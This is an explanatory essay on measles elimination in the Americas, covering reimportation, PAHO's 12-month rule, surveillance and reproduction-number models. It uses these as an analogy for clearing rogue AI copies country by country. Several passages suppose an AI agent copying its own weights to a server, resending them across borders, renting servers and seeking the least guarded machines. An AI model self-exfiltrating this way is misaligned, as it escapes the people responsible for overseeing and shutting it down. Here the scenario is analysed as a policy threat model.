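# Measles elimination lost through reimportation, and what it suggests about clearing rogue AI country by country

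## Measles, its vaccine and the question about rogue AI

Measles is a highly contagious viral disease, most common in children, and has had a vaccine since 1963. Many countries have stopped the virus from circulating within their borders while it continued to circulate elsewhere. In several of them, it has since begun circulating again after an infection arrived from abroad. Their experience bears on whether countries that shut down every artificial intelligence (AI) system running outside responsible human control on their territory would stay clear of such systems if other countries did not do the same.

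### How measles spreads

The virus infects the airways, and an infected person releases it by breathing, coughing or sneezing. It stays infectious in the air and on surfaces for up to two hours, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Measles* (2026), so a child can catch measles in a waiting room after the patient has gone home. The first symptoms are a fever, a cough, a runny nose and red eyes, which usually appear 7 to 14 days after exposure. The rash that makes measles recognizable follows three to five days later. Patients are infectious from four days before the rash until four days after it, so for about half of that time they seem to have a bad cold and may well be at school or on a plane.

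More than 90% of susceptible people (those with no immunity to measles) catch the virus when exposed to a patient in close quarters, according to Gastanaduy, Haber and colleagues (2021) in *Chapter 13* of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) vaccine textbook. They report that the rash appears an average of 14 days after exposure, so each link in a chain of transmission (a series of infections, each caught from an earlier one) takes roughly two weeks.

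Some features of the virus nonetheless make it possible to clear. People who recover are immune for life, as the physician Peter Panum described in 1846. Measles has no known animal reservoir, and doctors have not documented symptomless carriers, so the virus persists only by passing from one sick person to the next. It mutates, but Gastanaduy and colleagues report no mutation that has made the vaccine less effective. When the last patient in a place infects nobody, the virus is absent there until someone arrives with an infection caught elsewhere, which epidemiologists call an importation.

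Measles has no specific treatment, so controlling it depends almost entirely on prevention. Before the vaccine, measles killed an estimated 2.6 million people a year. In 2025 it infected nearly 10 million and killed about 72,000, according to WHO estimates in Global Issues' *Measles deaths hit historic low* (2026). Most deaths come from complications such as pneumonia and swelling of the brain.

### The basic reproduction number

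Epidemiologists express contagiousness as the basic reproduction number (R0), the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. The usual figure for measles is 12 to 18, while most estimates for seasonal influenza fall between 1 and 2.

The usual R0 figure for measles, 12 to 18, is less certain than its popularity suggests. In *The basic reproduction number (R0) of measles* (2017), Guerra and colleagues screened 10,883 citations and found only 18 studies that estimated R0 directly and properly accounted for existing immunity in the population. Those studies yielded 58 estimates. In *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* (2026), Fu, Sbarra and colleagues report that these ranged from 1.43 to 770, and set out to produce more comparable estimates.

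The analysis used 172 surveys of measles antibodies in blood, carried out in 57 low- and middle-income countries between 1963 and 2019. For each survey, it estimated R0 by finding the value at which a model of transmission and vaccination best matched the share of each age group that had antibodies. The reasoning is that when a virus spreads faster, children catch it and develop antibodies at a younger age. The estimates ran from 0.93 to 147. Only 22 of the 172 fell between 12 and 18, while 129 were lower and 21 were higher.

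Some of that spread surely comes from the method. Six surveys gave an R0 below 1, which taken literally would mean that measles could not sustain itself even in a population with no immunity. These surveys came from places close to elimination, where vaccination could account for most of the antibodies and there was little natural infection from which to estimate R0. The median R0 was 13.2 in surveys that covered only children and 5.19 in surveys that also included adults. But some of the variation is probably real, because R0 depends on how people live as well as on the virus. Fu and colleagues found slightly higher values where households were larger and slightly lower ones where human development was higher, though development explained less than 4% of the variation and population density showed no significant link.

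A cautious health ministry would plan for a high R0, because the more people each case can infect, the larger the share of the population that must be immune before the virus dies out.

### The vaccine

The measles vaccine contains a live but weakened virus and costs less than a dollar per child. Children need two doses. They usually get the first at nine months where measles is common and at 12 to 15 months elsewhere. The timing is a trade-off, since an early dose protects sooner but works less often, partly because antibodies from the mother can interfere with it.

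About 95% of children develop antibodies after one dose at 12 months, and more than 99% do after two, according to Gastanaduy and colleagues. Effectiveness is a different measure, the reduction in disease among vaccinated people. In their model, Fu and colleagues capped the effectiveness of two doses at 98%. For a single dose at nine months, they started from a central value of 77.5%, with wide uncertainty.

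The second dose mostly serves to catch children in whom the first one failed. From 1985 through 1988, when a single dose was standard in the United States, 68% of measles cases among US schoolchildren were in children who had received that dose on schedule. The vaccine still worked in most children, but so many had been given it that the few percent in whom it failed accounted for most of the cases. In 1989, US health authorities began to recommend a second dose.

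The usual target is for 95% of children to have both doses. *Chapter 7* of the CDC's disease surveillance manual describes this as the level generally considered necessary to suppress spread and prevent outbreaks. If 95 children in 100 have both doses and 99% of those respond, about 94 are immune, which leaves very little margin with a virus this contagious. In 2025, 84% of children worldwide received a first dose and 77% received both.

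National averages can also mislead. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's office for the Americas, asks for 95% coverage in every community (Xinhua, *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status*, 2026), because unvaccinated people tend to live near one another. WHO's South-East Asia Region shows the problem at a larger scale. It has the highest first-dose coverage of any region, at 96%, but nearly half of the world's measles cases in 2025 occurred there.

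### Control, elimination and eradication

Public health officials distinguish between control, elimination and eradication of a disease. Control means that a country keeps cases and deaths down to a level it accepts while the disease continues to circulate. Elimination means that a defined area with good surveillance has had no endemic transmission for at least 12 months. Transmission is endemic if a single chain of infection continues for 12 months or more, so imported cases may still occur after elimination. Eradication means that transmission has permanently ended worldwide.

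Smallpox is the only human disease that has been eradicated. An expert panel convened by WHO in 2010 concluded that measles could and should be eradicated too. *Measles Vaccination Coverage and Anti-Measles Herd Immunity Levels in the World* gives the standard reasons: humans are the only reservoir, the vaccines work, and intensive surveillance with sensitive tests can detect every new case. In practice, most cases go unreported. Minta, Ferrari and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Toward Measles Elimination*, estimated that 9.2 million people caught measles in 2022. Countries reported 205,153 cases that year, or about one in 45.

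All six WHO regions have committed to eliminating measles, but only the Americas have ever done so. According to PAHO's director, Barbosa (2026), in *Press Briefing*, the region achieved elimination in 2016, lost the status in 2018 after the virus took hold again in Venezuela and then Brazil, and regained it in 2024. It lost the status again in November 2025, when PAHO (2025) announced that measles had been circulating in Canada for at least 12 months. A year later, PAHO (2026) added Bolivia, Mexico and the United States to the countries that had lost their national status.

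That left 92 countries with verified elimination, a little under half of WHO's 194 members and three fewer than at the end of 2025. These countries trade and exchange travellers every day with countries where measles was never eliminated.

### Weights, running copies and rogue AI

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a large file of numbers called weights. Developers adjust these numbers in a long and expensive process called training until the model performs well. The resulting file is as easy to copy as any other file of its size, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

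Storing a large AI model takes much less hardware than running it. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized disk and crosses a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. To run the model, a computer has to do arithmetic with a large share of those weights for every word or so of output, and to do this at a useful speed it has to keep them in the fast memory of specialised chips. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, a model of this size needs at least ten of them working together. The machines also need electricity and cooling, and somebody has to own or rent them. Much smaller models can run on a single chip or a good laptop.

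A rogue AI copy is a running instance of a model that no accountable person or organisation controls. One could arise if thieves stole a model's weights, ran the model and then lost control of it. An AI agent, a model set up to take actions on a computer by itself, might also copy its own weights to a server and start a second instance there. Either way, the copy runs on hardware in some country, and that country's government could in principle find it and switch it off, so it makes sense to talk about clearing rogue AI country by country.

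A file of weights on a disk does nothing until someone loads it, so by this definition it is not a rogue AI copy. But a country that has shut down every running copy may still contain files from which a new one could start.

Suppose a group of cooperating countries has found and shut down every rogue AI copy on its territory. Copies are still running in other countries, on machines connected to the same internet. One of them might send its weights back across the border or rent a server in a cleared country. The group could conceivably stay clear for decades, or it could have rogue copies again within a week.

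### Why compare it with measles

Measles is a useful comparison because people have already tried to eliminate it from a whole hemisphere while it circulated everywhere else. Smallpox would be a worse guide because it no longer exists in the wild, and no country has to guard against cases arriving from its neighbours.

The United States declared measles eliminated in 2000 and kept that status until November 2026, even though the CDC counted a median of 28 importations a year between 2001 and 2019. So a cleared territory can stay clear for a long time under steady reimportation, but it can also fail to, as happened in Venezuela, Brazil and Canada.

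This suggests two hypotheses about AI. The first is that the number of arrivals matters less than the conditions they meet. An imported case among immune people usually causes no outbreak, and a rogue AI copy that reaches a country where it cannot obtain computing power might also fail to spread. The second is that protection can weaken long before anyone sees the consequences. Minta and colleagues describe how children who missed their vaccinations during the COVID-19 pandemic accumulated into a large susceptible population, and a country that relaxed its checks on who rents computing power might gradually become vulnerable in the same way without noticing.

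The comparison can suggest such ideas but cannot prove them. Unlike the measles virus, which cannot search for the least protected town, a capable AI system might well search for the least guarded server. Computers also have no close equivalent of the lifelong immunity that follows infection, and much of the success against measles depends on that immunity. The epidemiologists and health agencies named above write only about measles. Applying their findings to AI is an inference, and each step of it needs its own evidence about AI.

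## What measles elimination means and how the Americas reached it

A country can record thousands of measles cases in a year and still count as having eliminated the disease, because elimination is defined by how long any single chain of transmission lasts inside the country, not by the number of cases.

### The definitions and the 12-month rule

Elimination requires 12 months without endemic transmission. The virus in an endemic chain may be "indigenous or imported", according to the WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Eliminating measles and rubella* (2014). An endemic case is one that results from such a chain and is confirmed by a laboratory result or a known link to another patient. WHO calls it re-establishment when a chain continues unbroken for 12 months or more in an area that had eliminated measles.

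If a traveller brings measles home and infects relatives and classmates, the country keeps its status as long as the chain ends within 12 months. If the chain lasts longer, the country loses its status even though the virus came from abroad. Importations into the Americas are common. *Sustaining measles and rubella elimination through the Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission*, by Andrus, Santos and colleagues, cites PAHO data suggesting more than 300 between 2010 and 2020, mostly from Europe and southern Asia. Jon Andrus chairs the commission, an independent panel that advises PAHO on whether countries have kept measles elimination.

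According to PAHO's *Measles and Rubella Elimination Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission*, the viruses along the chain must also share a genotype (one of the broad genetic groups of measles viruses) and a lineage (a group with a recent common ancestor). A year of measles cases caused by unrelated viruses does not count as endemic.

Any such cut-off is partly arbitrary, but a year covers every season and a full school calendar. A chain of transmission that lasts that long has probably survived the conditions least favorable to the virus.

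PAHO does not extend the 12 months for any country, but the review can come much later. PAHO counts the period from 20 January 2025 for the United States and from 1 February 2025 for Mexico (*Update on the review of measles elimination status*, 2026), so both outbreaks reached one year early in 2026. PAHO nonetheless scheduled both reviews for the commission's annual meeting in November, partly because US health authorities were still sequencing virus genomes. The two countries probably kept their status for more than nine months after they stopped qualifying for it.

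A whole region has to wait longer for its first verification. The WHO Regional Office for Europe requires at least 36 months without endemic cases in every member state, followed by at least three more years of annual reports. The United Kingdom qualified in 2017 after demonstrating three years without endemic cases, according to History of Vaccines' *How regions earn and keep their measles free status*. For a single country in the Americas, PAHO now asks for 12 consecutive months without endemic cases, plus evidence on vaccination, surveillance and outbreak response.

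The Americas lose their regional elimination status if measles becomes endemic again in any one of PAHO's 35 countries and 12 territories. Suppose each of the 47 had a 1% chance of losing elimination in a given year, independently of the others. The region's chance of losing it that year would be 1 − 0.99^47, or about 38%. Real outbreaks are not independent, because measles spreads between neighbouring countries, but the calculation shows why a large region's status can be fragile even when nearly every member is doing well.

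### Proving that measles is absent

A country that tests nobody will find no measles, so PAHO also sets standards for surveillance. Doctors should report at least two suspected cases of measles or rubella per 100,000 people each year, which means a country of 10 million should investigate at least 200. Rubella, or German measles, is a milder disease that can cause severe birth defects, and the Americas set out to eliminate it with a combined vaccine. PAHO counts anyone with a rash and a fever as a suspected case. Many illnesses cause both, so a country that is looking properly will report suspected cases even when it has no measles.

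PAHO's *Plan of Action for the Sustainability of Measles, Rubella, and Congenital Rubella* (2024) adds that a country must meet at least three of these five indicators:

- health workers adequately investigate at least 80% of suspected cases;
- they take adequate blood samples from at least 80% of them;
- at least 80% of the samples reach a laboratory within five days;
- the laboratory reports at least 80% of results within four days;
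- doctors report at least one suspected case of congenital rubella syndrome, the set of birth defects that rubella causes, per 10,000 live births.

Only 9 of the 33 countries that report such cases met the standard in 2023. In November of that year, the commission nonetheless concluded that no country in the region had endemic measles. It classed four countries as undetermined because their data were insufficient to verify them again. This category lets the commission withhold a verdict without declaring that the virus is back.

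Andrus and colleagues acknowledge other weak spots. Large areas of many of the bigger countries reported too few suspected cases. The United States and Canada do not use the rash-and-fever definition, so the commission expects them to search clinic, hospital and laboratory records for cases that doctors missed. A big measles outbreak would be hard to overlook because it puts so many children in hospital, but a chain of infection with only a few cases at a time in remote villages could well escape notice in a country with poor surveillance.

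### The campaign, 1994 to 2016

In 1994, after the Americas had stopped polio, PAHO's member states resolved to eliminate measles by 2000. Caribbean countries reached zero cases first, and their success persuaded the rest of the region to adopt the same methods.

The strategy had three parts, known as catch-up, keep-up and follow-up. In the catch-up campaign, a country vaccinated all children up to the age of about 14 within a short period, whether or not they had already had the vaccine or the disease. This made most of the susceptible children immune at once. Keep-up was the routine vaccination of each new group of infants. Every few years, a follow-up campaign offered a dose to all children aged one to four, again regardless of their history.

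Follow-up campaigns are necessary because routine vaccination always leaves some children susceptible, and their number grows every year. If 95% of infants get one dose and 95% of those respond, about 90% of infants become immune. After ten years, the number of susceptible children would equal one year's births. At 85% coverage, this would take about five years. PAHO recommends a national campaign every four years, or whenever the number of susceptible children reaches one year's births.

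Ropero, Kurtis and colleagues (2024), in *Vaccination Week in the Americas*, call this build-up the most serious obstacle to elimination. They conclude that high routine coverage is essential but not enough.

The region missed its deadline. In 2002, still-endemic measles caused an outbreak along the border between Venezuela and Colombia. The health ministers of the Andean countries and PAHO's director responded with the Sucre Agreement, which committed those countries to vaccinate during the same week. In the first such week, in June 2003, 19 countries and territories vaccinated more than 16 million people. The week became an annual event. In 2008, Guatemala, Honduras, Nicaragua and Panama ran their follow-up campaigns at the same time, which made the virus less likely to spread across a border to susceptible children.

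Over 22 years, countries used the week for 25 follow-up campaigns, which reached nearly 49 million children. Six countries also used it for "speed-up" campaigns that gave a combined measles and rubella vaccine to about 45 million adolescents and adults. These campaigns mainly targeted rubella, but they also protected adults whom earlier measles campaigns had missed.

These figures call for some caution. Reported coverage in the follow-up campaigns ranged from 73% to 114%, and a figure above 100% usually means that officials underestimated the number of children or counted some from outside the target group. Ropero and colleagues all work for PAHO, which organises the week, and their review cannot separate the week's effect from that of campaigns that countries would have run anyway. There is much less doubt that mass vaccination as a whole stopped measles, given how contagious the virus is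 and how long it had circulated before.

PAHO dates the last endemic case of this period to Venezuela in 2002, but Andrus and colleagues date the last endemic case in the Americas to 2015. They do not explain the difference, but the later date probably refers to an outbreak in the Brazilian state of Ceará that lasted from late 2013 to 2015. An outbreak that long would count as endemic under the 12-month rule, even though the virus came from abroad.

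From 2011 to 2016, an international committee of experts checked the evidence from every country and territory. It verified the elimination of rubella in April 2015 and of measles in September 2016, 22 years after the original resolution.

### The commission disbands and returns

The committee disbanded soon afterwards. Andrus and colleagues recall an expectation that countries would sustain their success with their own budgets and some help from PAHO. They write that nobody fully recognised how much support this would take, and that funding fell short. Many national programme managers thought the work of elimination was finished. Vaccination coverage in the region had been declining since 2011.

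In September 2017 the region's governments approved a plan calling for PAHO to create a new commission. PAHO had not done so by July 2018, when Venezuela lost its measles elimination status. Late that year, the proposal was only for a working group reporting to PAHO's technical advisers on vaccines. Jarbas Barbosa, then PAHO's assistant director and now its director, supported a full commission that reported to PAHO's leadership. The commission first met in January 2019, and Brazil lost its status on 5 February.

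It is hard to say whether the gap of more than two years made much difference. The commission does not vaccinate anyone, and Andrus and colleagues attribute both losses largely to responses that were too slow to contain the virus early. They also have an interest, as commission members who argue that nobody should disband it before the world has at least set a target for eliminating measles. But a standing panel would have read annual reports from both countries while their vaccination coverage fell, and its warnings might have had some influence on ministers.

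### Who decides

Every year, each member state sends the commission a report on vaccination, surveillance and any outbreaks, after a national committee of independent experts has endorsed it. The English-speaking Caribbean countries and Suriname instead share a committee and submit a joint report. Countries that have had an outbreak must also explain how it developed, what they did about it and why they declared it over. The commission can ask for more data or visit the country. It then sends a recommendation to PAHO's director, who makes the decision and announces it.

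PAHO's *The Measles and Rubella Post Elimination Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission* (2021) sets out rules meant to keep the commission independent. Its eight members are unpaid, serve for three years, sign a conflict-of-interest form and may not help run a member state's vaccination programme or measles laboratory. Their independence has limits, because the director can extend or end a membership and PAHO's immunization staff act as the secretariat. PAHO lists two experts from the United States, one of them the chair, and one from Mexico among the members. The commission still recommended withdrawing elimination status from both countries, as well as from Bolivia, in November 2026, and Barbosa accepted the recommendation, as Xinhua reported.

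A country that loses its elimination status faces no formal penalty. To regain it, the country must interrupt endemic transmission for at least 12 months, send PAHO a corrective action plan and strengthen its vaccination, surveillance and outbreak response. PAHO's *Regional Framework for the Monitoring and Re-Verification of Measles, Rubella* (2021) also requires proof that the country can sustain elimination.

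Regaining elimination status is harder than keeping it. A country does not lose its status because of low vaccination coverage alone, but low coverage may prevent it from regaining that status. Brazil had its last endemic case in mid-2022. In November 2023, more than a year later, the commission still found the evidence insufficient and left Brazil's status pending for another year.

At the press conference on the three new losses, Barbosa announced that Canada had interrupted the chain of transmission that ended its elimination status (quoted in 7 News Belize, *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge*, 2026). This is the first step toward regaining that status. The region can regain its own only when all four countries have eliminated measles again.

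### Hard cases

The United States came within weeks of losing its measles elimination status in the New York outbreak of 2018–19. An imported virus reached religious communities there that refused measles vaccination, then spread to the rest of the state and other parts of the country. Andrus and colleagues write that it took nearly a year of intense effort to stop it. The country kept its status because transmission ended just short of 12 months.

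Successive measles cases are roughly two weeks apart, so a few more infections in a row could have carried the chain past the limit. The United States would then have lost its elimination status in 2019 rather than 2026, with much the same level of vaccination and quality of response. When a chain ends this close to the limit, whether the country keeps its status depends partly on luck.

A country can have measles somewhere almost all the time and still keep its elimination status indefinitely, as long as every chain of transmission is short. Suppose a country receives 30 importations a year at random times, and each starts a chain that lasts two months. On average, five chains are under way at any moment (30 × 2/12). The chance that none is under way on a given day is e^−5, or about 0.7%, which amounts to two or three days a year.

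A country can keep its elimination status even if imported cases cause short chains of transmission. If importations stopped, measles would disappear from such a country within about two months, whereas a country with an endemic chain would still have measles even if it closed its borders completely. The definition depends on whether the virus can keep spreading in a country without new importations, because that is what the country's own vaccination programme most directly controls. In practice, 16 of the 18 countries in the Americas that had measles outbreaks between 2018 and 2023 stopped transmission within 12 months and kept their status.

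If a chain of transmission lasts seven months in one country and then seven more in its neighbour, it has lasted 14 months in the region but less than 12 in either country. PAHO's definition applies to "region or country", so the region could in principle lose its status while every country in it kept its own. None of the losses so far has happened this way.

Bolivia and Guatemala make an even stranger pair. PAHO's *Evaluación de riesgo para la salud pública sobre sarampión* (2026) gives the number of confirmed cases and deaths from the start of 2026 to early October. Here are the six countries with the most cases, with their status after the decision of 17 November:

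| Country | Cases in 2026 | Deaths | Elimination status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | 34,355 | 50 | Kept |
| Mexico | 13,595 | 23 | Lost, November 2026 |
| United States | 3,887 | 2 | Lost, November 2026 |
| Peru | 2,553 | 1 | Kept |
| Canada | 1,121 | 0 | Lost, November 2025 |
| Bolivia | 120 | 1 | Lost, November 2026 |

Guatemala had almost 300 times as many cases as Bolivia and 50 times as many deaths. But Bolivia lost its status because the commission found that one lineage had circulated there without interruption for at least 12 months. It made no such finding about Guatemala. If each patient infects one other person about two weeks later, a chain of transmission needs only about 26 links to last a year, so in theory a country could lose its status with fewer than 30 cases.

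Guatemala may not keep its status for long. Dominican Republic Post's *Why the US, Mexico and Guatemala may lose their measles-free status* (2026) listed it among five countries at risk as the November meeting began, and noted that the commission was examining data only through midyear. A week after the decision, Prensa Libre's *Sarampión en América* (2026) reported that PAHO might soon find that endemic transmission had returned to Guatemala as well. An outbreak of any size must last at least a year before it can meet the criterion.

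### What the status leaves out

Elimination status measures whether a virus has persisted in a territory. It is a poor guide to how many people are getting sick, as Guatemala shows, and gives little warning of future problems.

In 2022, only 9 of PAHO's 35 member states vaccinated at least 95% of children with a first dose. Only two reached that level in at least 80% of their municipalities, which matters more because measles spreads in unprotected communities. The region still regained its elimination status in 2024, but lost it again a year later. In 2025, first-dose coverage across the Americas was 88% and second-dose coverage 85%, according to PAHO. Andrus and colleagues accept that a country below 95% can stop outbreaks through rapid response and good surveillance, but doubt it can do so for long. A minister judging whether elimination will last should therefore look at local vaccination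 coverage and at how quickly health workers have contained recent importations.

Countries trying to clear rogue AI copies from their territory would need their own definition of elimination. They could keep the principle that an arrival counts as failure only if its descendants persist, but the 12-month threshold would be too long. A terabyte of weights takes about two hours to cross a one-gigabit connection, so a year would allow about 4,000 successive transfers, compared with about 26 successive infections in a chain of measles. Countries would also have to decide whether persistence is the right measure, since a copy might do serious harm even if it were shut down within a week.

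## Why an imported case dies out or takes hold

Most imported cases of measles lead to few further cases or none. Gastañaduy, Funk and colleagues (2019), in *Factors Associated With Measles Transmission in the United States*, examined all 2,218 cases confirmed in the country from 2001 to 2017. The cases formed 696 chains of transmission. In 490 of these the first known patient infected nobody, and 90 more ended with a second case. The other 116 were outbreaks of three or more cases. Half of them had five cases or fewer, the largest had 383, and none lasted longer than 121 days.

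Whether a chain of infection stops early depends mostly on how many of the people around the patient are susceptible, and partly on luck. A few short formulas describe both effects.

### The immunity threshold

Suppose a patient would infect 15 people if everyone were susceptible. If only one person in ten is susceptible and the patient meets people at random, about one in ten of those infections will happen, so the patient infects 1.5 people on average. In general,

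R = R0 × s

where s is the susceptible share of the population and R is the effective reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects given the immunity that exists. When R is 1.5, cases grow by half with each generation, meaning each step along the chain, or roughly every two weeks. When R is 0.75, they shrink by a quarter.

The dividing line is R = 1, or s = 1/R0, so the immune share has to exceed 1 − 1/R0. For measles, that is 91.7% if R0 is 12, 93.3% if it is 15 and 94.4% if it is 18. Rubella is much less contagious, with an R0 of 4 to 7 according to *Re-emergence of vaccine-preventable diseases in the post-elimination era* (Kumar and Lo, 2026). Its threshold is only 75% to 86%, so a country can keep rubella out at vaccination levels that let measles back in.

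*Assessment of the Status of Measles Elimination from Reported Outbreaks* (Gay, De Serres and colleagues, 2004) calls keeping R below 1 both necessary and sufficient for elimination. The usual vaccination target is for 95% of people to have both doses. If the vaccine is 97% effective, meeting that target leaves 7.85% of people susceptible. R is then about 0.94 if R0 is 12, 1.2 if it is 15 and 1.4 if it is 18. Coverage of 95% would therefore prevent sustained spread only if R0 were below about 12.7.

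Real countries have done better than this. In 2013, about 92% of US toddlers had received a measles vaccine, which on the same assumptions would put R at 1.3 even with an R0 of 12, but estimates of R for that period are between 0.5 and 0.7. The gap could exist because some children get vaccinated later, before starting school, nearly everyone born before the vaccine had measles as a child, and health departments trace and isolate contacts. R0 may also be lower than 12 in many places, as most of the estimates by Fu and colleagues suggest. The formula is useful for understanding what raises or lowers R, but it is a poor way to calculate R for a particular country.

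### Chains below the threshold

When R is below 1, one importation causes R further cases on average, those cause R² more, and so on. The expected size of the whole chain, including the imported case, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

Including the imported case, each importation leads to an average of 2 cases when R is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. The average rises more steeply as R approaches 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a case per importation, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. A country with 28 importations a year, the US median between 2001 and 2019, would expect 70 cases a year if R were 0.6 and 280 if it were 0.9. Health officials could easily attribute the increase to more importations when immunity has fallen close to the threshold.

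The same sum gives a quick way to estimate R without vaccination data. If each chain has 1/(1 − R) cases and one of them is imported, the imported share of all cases is 1 − R, so R is 1 minus the imported share.

*Call it what it is*, an opinion piece from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the share of US measles cases that came from abroad. The share was about 40% from 2001 to 2011, which implies an R of 0.6. It fell to 10% in 2025 and 6% in early 2026, implying 0.9 and 0.94. Outbreaks also became more frequent, with 64 between 2001 and 2011, 48 in 2025 alone and 30 in the first five and a half months of 2026.

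Where measles is well under control, this method agrees with others. Gay and colleagues used three methods on US cases from 1997 to 1999 and got an R of 0.6 to 0.7 from each. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* estimated R for 2014 to 2016 at 0.79 from the imported share, 0.83 from outbreak sizes and 0.76 from the number of generations outbreaks lasted.

### When the imported share misleads

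The method subtracts the imported share of cases from 1, so it can never give an R above 1, however fast measles is spreading. Suppose R is really 1.2 and health workers trace the spread from one imported case for five generations. On average they would find about ten cases, including the imported one, and the method would give an R of 0.9, which is the 2025 estimate for the United States. The true R could therefore be above 1 even when the method gives 0.9 or 0.94. Science Times' *1,952 Measles Cases and Counting* (2026) cites daily estimates that exceeded 1 on 285 of 376 days.

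Missed cases can bias the estimate of R in either direction. If doctors overlook an imported case but find the people it infected, the whole chain looks local and the estimate is too high. Gastañaduy and colleagues counted 573 imported cases but 696 chains, so at least 123 chains had no known imported source. Using the 573 imported cases gives an R of 0.74, while assuming one imported case per chain gives 0.69.

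Unreported local cases have the opposite effect. In WBHM's *U.S. measles cases continue to climb, with outbreaks across the country*, the vaccine scientist Paul Offit suggests that the US probably had closer to 5,000 cases, well above the official count. The report also describes a South Carolina patient whom officials could not link to any known case. If the country had 5,000 cases in 2025 and officials found every importation, the imported share would have been under 5% instead of 10%.

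A national average can also misrepresent the places it combines. The CDC's *Measles Update* (2025) counted 800 US cases from January to mid-April 2025, of which 48, or 6%, were imported, which implies a national R of 0.94. But 654 of the 800 cases belonged to a single outbreak in Texas, New Mexico and Oklahoma. If nearly all the importations were among the other 146 cases, about a third of those were imported, which implies an R of roughly 0.67 outside the outbreak. In most of the country, measles may have been spreading no more easily than in the late 1990s.

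### The chance that one case takes off

When R is above 1, a chain of infection can keep growing until it runs out of susceptible people or health workers stop it. But many chains die out early, because the first patient may happen to infect nobody.

Let x be the chance that a chain starting from one case eventually dies out. If the first patient infects two people, both of their chains must die out, which has a chance of x². If the patient infects three, the chance is x³. Averaging over every possible number of infections gives

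x = p₀ + p₁x + p₂x² + p₃x³ + …

where p₀ is the chance that a patient infects nobody, p₁ the chance of infecting one person, and so on. The answer depends on how infections vary between patients, which statisticians call the offspring distribution.

A common choice is the geometric distribution, in which each additional infection is equally likely to be the last. The right-hand side then adds up to 1/(1 + R − Rx), and the equation becomes (x − 1)(Rx − 1) = 0. When R is above 1, the solution that applies is x = 1/R. The chance that an importation takes off is therefore

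q = 1 − 1/R

This is about 17% if R is 1.2, 33% if it is 1.5 and 50% if it is 2.

Measles spreads more unevenly than this. Gastañaduy and colleagues identified 23 likely superspreading events, in which one patient infected at least five others. The largest involved about 18 infections. Most of the events occurred in hospitals, households, schools and similar settings. Of the 23 patients, 19 were unvaccinated and the other four had unknown vaccination status.

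In *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak*, Blumberg, Worden and colleagues (2015) describe this unevenness with a negative binomial distribution, whose parameter k is smaller when a few patients cause most of the infections. Their central estimate of k for US measles is 0.27. With R at 0.69, this implies that 71% of introductions should lead to no further infections, compared with 59% under a geometric distribution (k = 1). The observed figure for 2001 to 2017 was 70%, but this match is weaker evidence for the model than it appears because k was estimated from some of the same cases.

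Superspreading makes large outbreaks rarer but more explosive. If R is 1.2 and k is 0.27, an importation starts a large outbreak only about 7% of the time, compared with 17% in the geometric case. The average number of infections per patient is the same in both cases, but with superspreading 63% of patients infect nobody, so a chain is much more likely to end before it reaches someone who infects many people.

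In December 2014, about 40 Californians caught measles at Disneyland, and by the following April the state had 131 cases. Blumberg and colleagues estimated R from the 91 cases that occurred after those visitors went home. They left out the infections at the park because an outbreak chosen for its size makes a disease look more contagious than it is. Their estimate was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 1.04. R for measles in California was probably still below the threshold of 1, though the data could not rule out a value slightly above it.

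They also calculated that with an R of 0.52, their estimate for 2001 to 2011, and 60 introductions a year, the country should see an outbreak of at least 147 cases about once in 14,200 years. With more pessimistic values, it would be once in 140 years. But an outbreak of that size came less than 15 years after elimination, and the record for 2001 to 2017 includes one of 383 cases. A model with one R for the whole country seems to badly underestimate how often large outbreaks happen, most likely because unvaccinated people live and study together.

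### How long a country stays clear

Suppose λ importations arrive each year at random times and each has a chance q of taking off. On average, λq of them take off each year. The chance that none does in T years is

e^(−λqT)

With 28 importations a year, each with a 7% chance of taking off, about two would take off each year, and there would be a 14% chance that none would take off in a given year. Even if border measures stopped 90% of importations, the first would take off after five years on average, and the chance of staying clear for ten years would be only 14%.

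Below the threshold, each importation causes some cases, but a country can keep its elimination status through thousands of importations over the decades. Above the threshold, the country will lose that status unless it raises immunity in time, and having fewer importations only delays the loss. Mathew Kiang, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, compares travellers with measles to matches and under-vaccination to tinder (Savchuk, 2025, *Measles may be making a comeback in the U.S.*). If rogue AI copies have a similar threshold, stopping most arrivals in a country above it would likewise only delay their spread.

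The threshold is less sharp in practice. A chain with an R just below 1 will die out eventually, but it may last more than a year (about 26 generations). The chance of this is less than one in a million at an R of 0.6, but about 0.7% at 0.94, using the superspreading estimate for measles. At the higher R, a country with 28 importations a year could expect such a chain roughly every five years. A country therefore needs an R well below 1 to be confident of meeting the 12-month rule.

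From January 2020 through 2023, the longest chain of transmission in the United States lasted 63 days, according to the CDC. That is only four or five generations of infection. This period includes the first years of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people travelled and met less, so the 63-day figure may make the country look safer than it was.

An imported case can start an outbreak without making measles endemic. Kumar and Lo point out that the outcome also depends on whom the patient meets, how soon a doctor recognises the infection and how quickly health workers respond. A fast response lowers R during the outbreak. If each patient would infect 1.2 people, preventing one in five of those infections brings R below 1.

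### How susceptible people build up

Routine vaccination leaves some newborns susceptible every year, so countries run follow-up campaigns. A simple equation gives the time a country without these campaigns would stay below the threshold.

Let p be the share of each birth cohort that stays susceptible and b the number of births per person per year. In a population of constant size, births add bp to the susceptible share each year, and deaths remove bs if susceptible and immune people die at the same rate. The susceptible share therefore changes at a rate of b(p − s), which gives

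s(t) = p − (p − s₀)e^(−bt)

where s₀ is the share at the start and t is the time in years.

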